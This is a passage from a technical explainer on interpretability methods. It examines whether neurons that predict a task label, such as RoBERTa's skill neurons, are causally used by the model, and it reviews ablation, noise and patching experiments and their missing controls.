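They also disturbed neurons in the order of their rankings for other tasks. Accuracy on Tweet fell much more with the rankings for SST-2 and IMDB, the other two sentiment tasks, than with the rankings for different types of task. To compare all pairs of tasks, they defined the neuronal importance of a source task to an evaluation task as the area between two accuracy curves on the evaluation task, one for disturbing neurons in the source task's order and one for disturbing them in random order.

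With invented accuracies, the calculation looks like this:

| Share of neurons disturbed | Source task's order | Random order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 5% | 55 | 68 | 13 |
| 10% | 45 | 65 | 20 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$5 \cdot \frac{0 + 13}{2} + 5 \cdot \frac{13 + 20}{2} = 32.5 + 82.5 = 115$$

Dividing this by the width of 10 gives an average gap of 11.5 points. If a source task's top neurons mattered no more than random ones, its importance would be near zero.

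By this measure, too, the neurons of same-type tasks were clearly more important. But Wang and colleagues report the importances as z-scores. For each evaluation task, they subtract the average over source tasks and divide by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the effect. For example, areas of 115, 110 and 105 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do areas of 115, 60 and 5. The z-scores support the claim that related tasks rank above unrelated ones, but only the accuracy curves show how large the difference is.

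The comparison between tasks is better evidence than the comparison with random neurons. Ranking neurons by predictivity always picks ones that respond strongly to something, and these might matter more than random neurons for any task. But that would not explain why neurons ranked on film reviews matter more for tweets than neurons ranked on news topics do.

The result for predictivity doesn't extend to every neuron that someone might call selective. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* used the selectivity index and found that selective units in its networks were no more important than others. When Wang and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons by that index, disturbing the top ones did no more damage than disturbing random ones.

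### The same neurons in models adapted by other methods

Prompt tuning might have led the model to rely on these neurons. To test this, Wang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa in two other ways, then added noise to the neurons they had found with soft prompts. They used adapter-based tuning, which inserts small trainable layers into the model and leaves the existing weights unchanged, and BitFit, which trains only the model's biases, the constants each layer adds to its sums.

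In both kinds of model, accuracy again fell more when noise was added to neurons starting with the most predictive, and adding noise to the neurons of same-type tasks again had a larger effect. Because both methods keep the neurons' weights fixed, Wang and colleagues argue that the skill neurons most likely come from pretraining.

The premise is only partly true for BitFit. A neuron's activation is $f(x \cdot k_i + b_{1,i})$, and BitFit keeps $k_i$ fixed but trains the constant $b_{1,i}$, which controls how easily the neuron becomes active. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the neuron was inactive for the token vector (1, 0). Raising its constant from −1 to 0 would give it an activation of 0.5.

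*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) found that these constants were one of the two kinds of bias that training changed most. Training them alone brought BERT-base to 91.1% on SST-2, against 81.7% for the frozen model and 92.0% for training all its parameters. Ben-Zaken and colleagues still interpret BitFit's success as a sign that such training mainly exposes what the model learned in pretraining, because it changes so few numbers.

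The adapter result avoids this problem because adapters, like soft prompts, leave the neurons' constants unchanged, though both change the vectors that reach the neurons. The two experiments show that the neurons' importance does not depend on having a soft prompt. Pretraining is therefore the most likely common cause, although all three methods also trained on the same labelled data, which could have led them to use the same neurons in similar ways.

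### Keeping only the top neurons

If the skill neurons are sufficient for a task, the model should still do the task with the other neurons switched off. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this when they used skill neurons to make the model smaller. In the top nine layers, they kept the top 2% of neurons for a task active (about 550 of 27,648) and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. A fixed neuron always adds the same vector, so they merged these vectors into the layers' constants. This cut the model to 66.6% of its parameters and made it about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. They then ran prompt tuning on the smaller model.

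| Task | Full model | Top 2% in nine layers |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 2.0 |
| IMDB | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Tweet | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.9 |
| MNLI | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 70.0 ± 1.1 |
| QNLI | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 81.0 ± 1.0 |
| AG News | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.0 ± 0.1 |

These accuracies are high for a model in which 98% of the neurons in three quarters of the layers no longer vary with the input. Accuracy drops most on MNLI and QNLI, where the model has to compare two pieces of text.

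This is only partial evidence that the top neurons are sufficient. The three lowest layers kept all their neurons, and self-attention remained intact in every layer. The new soft prompt could also have learned to route information around the missing neurons. The result therefore shows what the smaller model can learn to do, but the original model may do the task differently.

Two comparisons would make the evidence stronger. One is a model with no active neurons in the top nine layers, a condition Shilov and colleagues add. If that model also reached 89% on SST-2 after prompt tuning, the top 2% would have contributed nothing. The other is a model that keeps a random 2% of the neurons. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the 89.3% depends on the skill neurons.

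### Equal noise on unequal neurons

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disrupts some neurons' signals more than others'. If one neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 5 and another's from 0 to 0.1, the noise barely affects the first neuron's signal but obscures the second's.

In the invented network, adding this noise to B leaves the accuracy at 99.7%. If we divide B's activations by ten and raise its weight from 2 to 20, the network computes the same scores when there is no noise. But adding the same noise to B now changes the score ten times as much, and accuracy falls to 78%. B's predictivity is 100% in both versions. By this test, B would count as unimportant in the first version and important in the second, although the only difference is the scale of its activations, which the new weight offsets.

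Adding noise can also make an uninformative neuron look useful. With B and D on their original scales, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers accuracy to 78% when added to B and to 85% when added to D. D carries no information about the label, so accuracy drops only because the noise pushes some scores past the threshold.

Adding noise $\varepsilon$ to neuron $i$ adds $\varepsilon v_i$ to the layer's output, where $v_i$ is the neuron's vector of output weights. The size of this disturbance depends on the output weights and not on the neuron's activation. If predictive neurons had larger output weights than average, Wang and colleagues' test would exaggerate their importance.

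Wang and colleagues cite *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) for the use of noise, but that work scaled the noise so that its length was 10% of the length of the layer's input. This adjusts for differences between layers, but not between neurons in the same layer. To adjust for those too, a researcher can make the noise proportional to the standard deviation of each neuron's activation. The two versions of B would then lose equal accuracy, and D, which never varies, would get no noise. Zero or mean ablation of the same neurons would also be a useful check, since both remove a signal whatever its scale.

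### Random neurons from the same layers

When Wang and colleagues disturbed neurons in random order, they did not match them by layer to the most predictive neurons. Disturbing a random 5% of RoBERTa-base's neurons affects about 154 in each layer. The top 5% by predictivity are probably spread much less evenly, since Ackermann and Ohmer found highly predictive neurons mostly in the upper layers. Part of the difference between the two accuracy curves might therefore come from which layers the neurons are in.

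It is hard to tell which way this would bias the result. In an image network with 19 layers, Arora and colleagues found that noise faded quickly as it passed through later layers. If RoBERTa behaves the same way, noise in the lower layers does little harm, so random neurons look less important than they would if they were all in the upper layers. But early layers can also be the most fragile. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers at a time from a small Qwen model and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity averaged 350 in trials that kept the first layer and was 204,370 in a trial that removed it. Removing whole layers is far more drastic than adding noise to some neurons, but the example shows how much a random control can depend on a single draw.

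Matching by layer means that if 300 of the top 500 neurons are in layer 12 and 200 are in layer 11, each random group should contain 300 other neurons from layer 12 and 200 others from layer 11. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) did this for attention heads in models with about a billion parameters, with ten random draws per comparison. The draws gave almost identical results for some groups, but varied so much for groups concentrated in the first layer that the paper advises against using those draws as a tight baseline.

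Ten draws are also few for a statistical test. If the selected group does more damage than all ten random ones, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, by the same formula as for untrained copies. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 draws.

The comparison between source tasks partly makes up for the missing control. If the top neurons for news topics are in mostly the same layers as those for sentiment, their effect on Tweet is a better baseline than the effect of random neurons.

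### General damage and loss of a skill

If zeroing neurons leaves a model unable to process text at all, the model will also fail at classifying film reviews. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, including channels in the attention layers, that are highly active whatever the task. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, zeroing 90 of them, or 0.0072% of the total, reduced accuracy to 0 on all four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual problems and programming. Zeroing 90 random neurons reduced accuracy on general knowledge only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Anyone who had tested only the mathematics benchmark could have mistaken the highly active neurons for mathematics neurons.

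Mean ablation doesn't prevent this mistake. When Ji and colleagues replaced the units' activations with their average over a response, accuracy was still 0 on all four benchmarks. Unlike D in the invented network, these units change value from token to token, and the model depends on those changes.

Researchers often measure perplexity to check for general damage, but this can miss a collapse in benchmark accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the corresponding units raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, while accuracy on all four benchmarks again fell to 0.

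Testing other tasks as well is better, but some tasks are more fragile than others. Zeroing 126 random units in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmark from 94.2% to 63.8% and left general knowledge unchanged at about 82%. Because the units were chosen at random, this difference is not evidence that they specialize in mathematics. To rule out fragility, a researcher needs to find one group of neurons whose zeroing harms sentiment classification more than topic classification, and another with the opposite effect.

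*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test with 46 tasks in six models. Ablating neurons selected for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. When the models generated text without the language neurons, they made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Without the neurons for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

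Another control is to compare interventions that harm overall language modelling equally. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, recommends doing this when removing parameters, and also varying the share removed. For skill neurons, this would mean disturbing more random neurons until perplexity rises as much as it does when the skill neurons are disturbed, then comparing accuracy on the task.

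Even on a single task, accuracy can drop for different reasons. Zeroing D alone, or B and C together, lowers the invented network's accuracy to 50%. Without D, positive inputs still score 4.5 and negative ones 0.5, so moving the threshold from 0 to 2 would restore every answer. Without B and C, all inputs have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A researcher can tell these cases apart by checking how often a positive review scores higher than a negative one, which is always without D and never without B and C. If noise on the skill neurons only made RoBERTa favour one label word, accuracy would fall even though the model could still tell the reviews apart.

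### Effects of groups and of single neurons

In RoBERTa-base, 1% of the neurons is 369. A drop in accuracy after disturbing them is evidence that the model uses at least one of them, but not that it uses them all. The group could include many neurons like A.

It also does not follow that any single neuron is indispensable. Shilov and colleagues examined a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured how much an ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Zeroing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on text ending in "an", while zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

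To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, then removed neurons from the group one by one and averaged the results over 100 texts.

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any single one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest one and one other | 0.65 |
| These two and a third | 2.20 |
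| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron was nearly sufficient on its own, with a divergence of 0.68 when it was the only one left. Removing it from the full group changed almost nothing, because the others compensated. These neurons resemble B and C. Removing them one at a time would have made them all seem unimportant.

Other groups are organized differently. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

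Models can also compensate for an ablation through backup components, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as contributing little in normal operation but more when another component fails. They cite *The Hydra Effect* for an estimate that this recovers about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a component that contributes 10 units to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3. A small effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. To measure what a neuron contributes, researchers have to ablate it together with its likely substitutes. There are far too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers need a way to choose among them, such as a ranking or a gradient-based estimate.

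## Experiments in which predictive neurons and used neurons differ

Researchers have tested whether the neurons that best predict a label are also the ones a model uses. If they always were, ranking neurons by predictivity would make most interventions unnecessary. The experiments rank neurons this way, change them while the model runs, and check whether changing the top-ranked ones has the largest effect. Results vary between studies, partly because the studies measured prediction differently and partly because they changed the neurons in different ways.

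### Class selectivity in image networks

The experiments in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* covered three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. A unit was a single neuron in the digit network. In the other two it was a feature map, which is all the activations that one filter produces across an image. For each unit, the researchers calculated a selectivity index

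$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit with the same mean for every class. The researchers then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

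Selective units were no more important than the rest. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where zeroing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, zeroing selective maps did no more damage than zeroing others.

Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Early feature maps were also less selective in general, and removing them did more damage. Pooling the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer, so −0.428 probably overstates the effect.

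The test could also miss a real dependence. Zeroing one unit does little if others carry the same signal, as neurons B and C do in the invented network. The total loss also doesn't show which classes are affected. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, describe a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues in which ablating class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, but accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

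### Why predictivity did better than the selectivity index

Wang and colleagues found that disturbing predictive neurons does far more damage than disturbing random ones, which seems to contradict the image results. But when they ranked RoBERTa's neurons by the selectivity index instead, disturbing the top ones did no more damage than disturbing random ones. They conclude that the main difference between the two studies is how they define selectivity.

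The definitions can disagree completely. Here are two invented neurons in a model that reads equal numbers of positive and negative reviews:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Selectivity index | Predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely active neuron | 1 for 5% of reviews, otherwise 0 | always 0 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Always active neuron | always 11 | always 10 | 0.05 | 100% |

The rarely active neuron gets the highest possible index because it is never active for negative reviews, but it contributes nothing on 95% of the positive ones. The always active neuron separates the labels perfectly but gets an index near zero, because the index divides the difference between the mean activations for the two labels by their sum, and this neuron's difference is small relative to its sum.

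The index also assumes that activations are never negative. That was true of the image networks, which used ReLU, but RoBERTa's activation function can produce small negative values. If a neuron's two class means were 0.010 and −0.009, its index would be 0.019/0.001 = 19, far above the maximum of 1 for non-negative activations, although the neuron is almost inactive. Wang and colleagues don't mention a correction for this. The index may have done badly in RoBERTa partly because it ranked such neurons highest. In that case, its poor results would be weak evidence about how it works in image networks.

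The definition cannot be the whole explanation either. The image experiments also used mutual information, which measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the class and would give the always active neuron the highest possible score. Mutual information was still a poor guide to importance in general, and was somewhat related to it only in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

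Another difference is that Wang and colleagues disturbed growing groups of neurons, while the image experiments compared selectivity with the effect of removing one unit at a time. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues tried both in 2018 and found that selectivity looked unimportant when they ablated units one at a time, but beneficial when they ablated them cumulatively. That fits the idea that removing one redundant unit has little effect because other units can compensate.

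### Training selectivity away

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation altogether. They asked whether a network needs class-selective units in the first place, and tested this by training networks to have fewer of them. Their training loss was

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index over the network's units, leaving out the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

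| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | down about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | down 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | down about 1% |

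Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the smallest reward tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at the largest.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading each class signal over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations of units. These combinations were more selective than single units, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew. So the networks had not simply moved the same selectivity into combinations of units.

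This is good evidence that image classifiers can do without class-selective units if training discourages them, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. Only intervening on an existing pretrained model can show whether it uses its skill neurons. Leavitt and Morcos also note that their results cover only convolutional networks trained on image classification.

### Changing the grammar of a word

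For language models, Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings of the dimensions of a word's representation by how well changing the top-ranked dimensions could change the model's output. They ran multilingual BERT on unmasked sentences, changed some dimensions of a word's representation at layer 2, 7 or 12, and checked which word the model then produced in that position.

Each intervention was meant to change one grammatical attribute and nothing else. For an intervention on tense, turning "makes" into "made" counted as a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" did not. Using an automatic language analyser to check this restricted the experiments to English, Spanish and French.

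Setting dimensions to zero hardly worked as a way to change the grammar. In most settings, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 dimensions at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at the later layers, did not raise the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", and with 600 to 700 dimensions zeroed it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. In some settings, zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions changed the grammar more successfully than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

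They had more success with shifting the dimensions towards the other grammatical value. To turn value $z$ into value $z'$, they changed each selected dimension $j$ to

$$h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the dimension's mean over training words with value $z$. The factor $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked dimension and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked one.

For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions of the Probeless ranking made 49% of outputs wrong, and 37% of all outputs were the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions made only 1% of outputs wrong, and none of those errors was a change of gender. Someone who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that the model doesn't use these dimensions.

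Redundant information would explain both results. The model can do without the 50 dimensions because the other 718 still indicate the word and its gender. But it is sensitive to the 50, which can outweigh the rest when they strongly indicate the opposite gender. The task may also favour redundancy, because the word was visible in the input and the model mostly had to reproduce it.

Antverg and Belinkov then compared the three rankings by adding dimensions until the success rate levelled off. The table shows averages over the nine settings in their main results, which are English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender at each of the three layers.

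| Ranking | Right word, wrong grammatical value | Dimensions shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 32% | 79 |
| Gaussian | 25% | 96 |
| Probeless | 36% | 44 |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with small sets of dimensions, but here it had the lowest success rate and needed the most dimensions. Probeless, usually the worst for probing, needed the fewest dimensions, or tied for the fewest, in all nine settings. However, it was less precise, and a relatively large share of its errors were unrelated to the attribute. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear and Probeless rankings were the best, and the Gaussian ranking was again worse.

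However, the comparison favours Probeless. The intervention moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between its two means, and Probeless ranks dimensions by that difference, so it tends to produce the largest shift for a given number of dimensions. A dimension with equal means would not move, so the intervention can't reveal whether the model uses it. The reversed Probeless ranking therefore had almost no chance of changing the output. A fairer comparison would scale the shifts so that every ranking moved the representation by the same total distance.

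The shifts were also unnaturally strong. If a dimension's means are 0.1 for masculine and 0.3 for feminine words, a factor of 8 moves a typical masculine word from 0.1 to 1.7, far past the feminine mean. Smaller factors changed the grammar less often. The model does respond to these dimensions, but such values may rarely occur when it processes ordinary text.

### Skill neurons in RoBERTa and T5

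Ackermann and Ohmer tested the original claims about skill neurons in RoBERTa-base and T5-base. T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The method needs activations at the soft-prompt tokens, so they could apply it only to the encoder. They used eight datasets, covering sentiment, paraphrases, ethical judgments and whether a sentence answers a question, with five 100-token soft prompts per dataset.

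The main findings replicated. Each model had a few highly predictive neurons for each dataset, and in RoBERTa their predictivity largely matched the model's accuracy. In T5, the best neurons' predictivity was equal to the model's accuracy or slightly lower, perhaps because more predictive neurons are in the decoder.

To test how important the predictive neurons are, Ackermann and Ohmer zeroed up to 15% of the neurons. They did this rather than add noise because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same noise would have disturbed the two models very differently. On all eight datasets and in both models, zeroing the most predictive neurons reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random ones. They analysed each layer separately, so the random neurons were probably distributed across layers in the same way as the predictive ones. The original experiment had not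 ensured this.

This is the best independent evidence that models use their skill neurons as a group. The evidence is weaker for T5, because many T5 neurons are inactive on almost every input, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. Ackermann and Ohmer point out that this is partly why zeroing random neurons hardly affected T5's accuracy. A control group drawn only from active neurons would show whether predictive neurons matter more than other active ones.

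They then tested the same soft prompts on altered examples designed to fool models. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, altered | T5, original | T5, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (same question or not) | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question) | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

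RoBERTa did worse than guessing on all three altered sets. This is less surprising given that the alterations were developed against models based on BERT and RoBERTa, which gave T5 an advantage.

T5's neuron rankings for the original and altered examples were similar, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.84, while RoBERTa's were almost unrelated. To test whether the models also use the same neurons, Ackermann and Ohmer zeroed the neurons found on the original data and tested the models on the altered data, then did the reverse. This harmed T5's performance more than zeroing random neurons did, but it harmed RoBERTa's no more than zeroing random neurons, and sometimes less.

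Only one of the two RoBERTa tests is informative. RoBERTa's accuracy on the altered data starts below 50%, so an intervention that made its answers random would raise it. The reverse test doesn't have this problem, because accuracy on the original data starts at 87% or more. It shows that the neurons that best predict the altered examples' labels are no more important than random neurons to RoBERTa's performance on the original task.

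These neurons may predict a label that the model doesn't use them to produce, or they may only have seemed to predict it. Each altered dataset has only around a hundred examples, so some neurons would score high by chance. A researcher could check for this by finding the neurons on half of the altered examples and testing whether they still predict the labels of the other half.

### When neurons seem to beat the model

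On the altered data, almost all neurons had a higher predictivity than the model's accuracy. For RoBERTa, the 50% floor on predictivity is enough to explain this. Ackermann and Ohmer reply that the most predictive neurons beat the model even without reversing their predictions. But a neuron with random predictions would have a raw accuracy of about 50%, which is already higher than RoBERTa's 37.2% to 45.3%, so this doesn't show that the neurons carry information the model fails to use.

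The floor can't fully explain the T5 results on QQP and QNLI, where the model's accuracy was about 60%. Here two other effects matter:

- **Choosing the best token.** With only about 100 examples, this alone could lift a typical neuron with no information to as much as 64%.
- **Unequal labels.** The altered QQP set is split 41% to 59%, so a neuron that always gives the same guess has a predictivity of 59%.

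Because the QQP labels are unbalanced, T5 would get the same 59.2% accuracy on the altered pairs by always choosing the more common label, so its advantage over RoBERTa there may not reflect any understanding of the questions. The QNLI labels are balanced, so T5's accuracy of 60.1% on that task shows a real advantage.

When a model is mostly wrong, reversing guesses could make a neuron responsible for the model's mistakes look like one that predicts the correct label. For example, a neuron whose guess always matched RoBERTa's answer on the altered QQP pairs would have an accuracy of 37.2%, which reversal would turn into a predictivity of 62.8%. Choosing each neuron's token and direction on the original examples, then measuring its accuracy on the altered ones, would avoid this problem and also remove most of the advantage from choosing the best token.

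Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps activating the same skill neurons on altered data. This is only a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from two models and three datasets, and the SST-2 results count against it. T5's neuron rankings for the original and altered reviews had a correlation of at least 0.57, but its accuracy fell to 45.4%, almost the same as RoBERTa's.

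### Information where the model does not need it

Information can be easy to read from a model yet have no effect on its answer because it is in the wrong place or appears too late. Two studies show this for model components larger than single neurons.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. The model turns each image patch into a token and predicts the count from an additional summary token. They trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens. They also patched activations by copying a token's vector from the model's run on one image into its run on an image with a different count.

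| Layers | Token | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | patch with a shape | poorly | yes |
| Middle | summary | over 90% | no |
| Final | patch with a shape | over 90% | no |
| Final | summary | over 90% | yes |

Huang and Chang took a shape that was in both images and copied its middle-layer vector from the two-shape image to the one-shape image. The target image still had one shape, but the model now answered "two". So the model used information in the vector about the rest of the two-shape image, although a probe could barely read the count from that vector.

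The final patch tokens are the opposite case. They contain the count, but attention has little or no opportunity left to move it to the summary token. Soft-prompt tokens in RoBERTa's last layer have the same limitation, which matters in practice because highly predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers.

The mismatch in the middle layers is less certain. The dataset had only 1,000 images and the probes were linear, so a larger or more flexible probe might have read the count better. Patching also replaces everything in a token, not just the count. With three or four shapes, it often moved the answer in the right direction without reaching the correct number, suggesting that the tokens held a partial or approximate signal. Huang and Chang tested 20 image pairs in one trained model.

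Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used a task where the necessary information is known exactly. They trained small two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs to track which bracket was opened most recently and is still open, but not the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

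Linear probes could still predict the depth from the models' representations, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth in the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probes used did not reduce accuracy in those versions. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a random attention connection lowered it by only 0.014.

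They also removed the directions that encoded the distance between brackets. At low ranks, this had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it substantially. In this case, choosing directions that a probe could read was worse than choosing at random for finding what the model needs.

In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, and found that the same depth and distance directions help determine which bracket it selects. They think attention probably does use this information, so the removal experiments show only that the models can manage without these directions. The comparison is also uneven, since blocking the connection to the matching bracket cuts the main route for the one fact the task requires.

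### Units that matter without predicting the label

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, ranked the same units both ways. They gave five language models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. They found the attention heads most important for this task, then ranked the individual dimensions of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons.

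The causal ranking scored each dimension by how much the log-probability of the right answer dropped when that dimension was set to zero. The predictive ranking sorted each dimension's activations into eight bins and scored the dimension by information gain, which is how much knowing the bin reduced uncertainty about whether the prompt asked for network information or was an ordinary question.

The same dimension came first in both rankings in only one of the five models. In three others, the top dimensions differed but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads.

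A mismatch between the most predictive dimension and the most causally important one doesn't necessarily mean much. If ten dimensions predict the label almost perfectly, tiny differences decide which of them ranks first. A better check is how well the most causally important dimension predicts the label. Kadir and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen network prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other prompt, where 0.5 is chance.

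| Model | AUC of the most important dimension | AUC of random dimensions in the same head |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.675 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.633 |

In four models, the dimension that mattered most also predicted the label very well, though it was usually not the most predictive one. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the most important dimension predicted the label no better than a random one, while a classifier on the whole head reached an AUC of 1.000.

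A unit like this could matter because it carries the content of the answer. If a dimension helps the model copy the right digits, its activation may depend on which IP address is in the record. The activation could then be high for some network prompts and low for others, making it a poor predictor of whether a prompt asks for an address. Similarly, a neuron that helps the model process negation might be important for classifying the sentiment of reviews without being more active for either label.

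The predictive units also did poorly on new data. Kadir and colleagues applied their classifiers to internet records from another source, with trivia questions as the negative examples. Classifiers on whole heads had AUCs of at least 0.971, but the single-dimension classifier fell below chance in three of the five models. In Qwen3.5-9B, its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.285, so the dimension's relationship to the label had reversed. Each of these results comes from a single run per model.

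### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, began with a probe whose direction the model uses. The probe separates true from false factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model, instructed to answer deceptively, output either "True" or "False". Removing the whole probe direction from the model's activations flipped 18.1% of its answers.

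They wanted to find out which parts of that direction were responsible. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features, with only a few features active at a time. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the probe has weights $w$, the probe's reading of the activations $h$ is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

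Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The 27% came from removing 54 features, and removing 16 flipped 13%. When the features were selected on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

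Some difference between these groups is expected, because the probe-only group excludes the features to which the output is most sensitive. A comparison of different ways to choose 16 features is more informative:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including activation | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% |
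| Sensitivity of the output only | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The most effective group was chosen using only the probe, not the model's output. It flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction. Unlike the alignment ranking, this method took account of how active each feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5, but ranking by alignment puts the first feature higher.

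The paper's title is therefore stronger than this experiment supports. The experiment shows that, without the activations, a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, much as a linear probe's weights are misleading when neurons have different scales. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to rankings that leave out activation. Sensitivity alone did no better, even though it comes from the model's output, because it describes only very small changes.

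It is also unclear whether the shared features carry information about truth. Before the intervention, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 test statements. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False", and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". This could happen if the features pushed every answer towards "True", like neuron D in the invented network, which carried no information about the label. Checking whether the model without these features still prefers "True" more strongly for true statements than for false ones would settle this.

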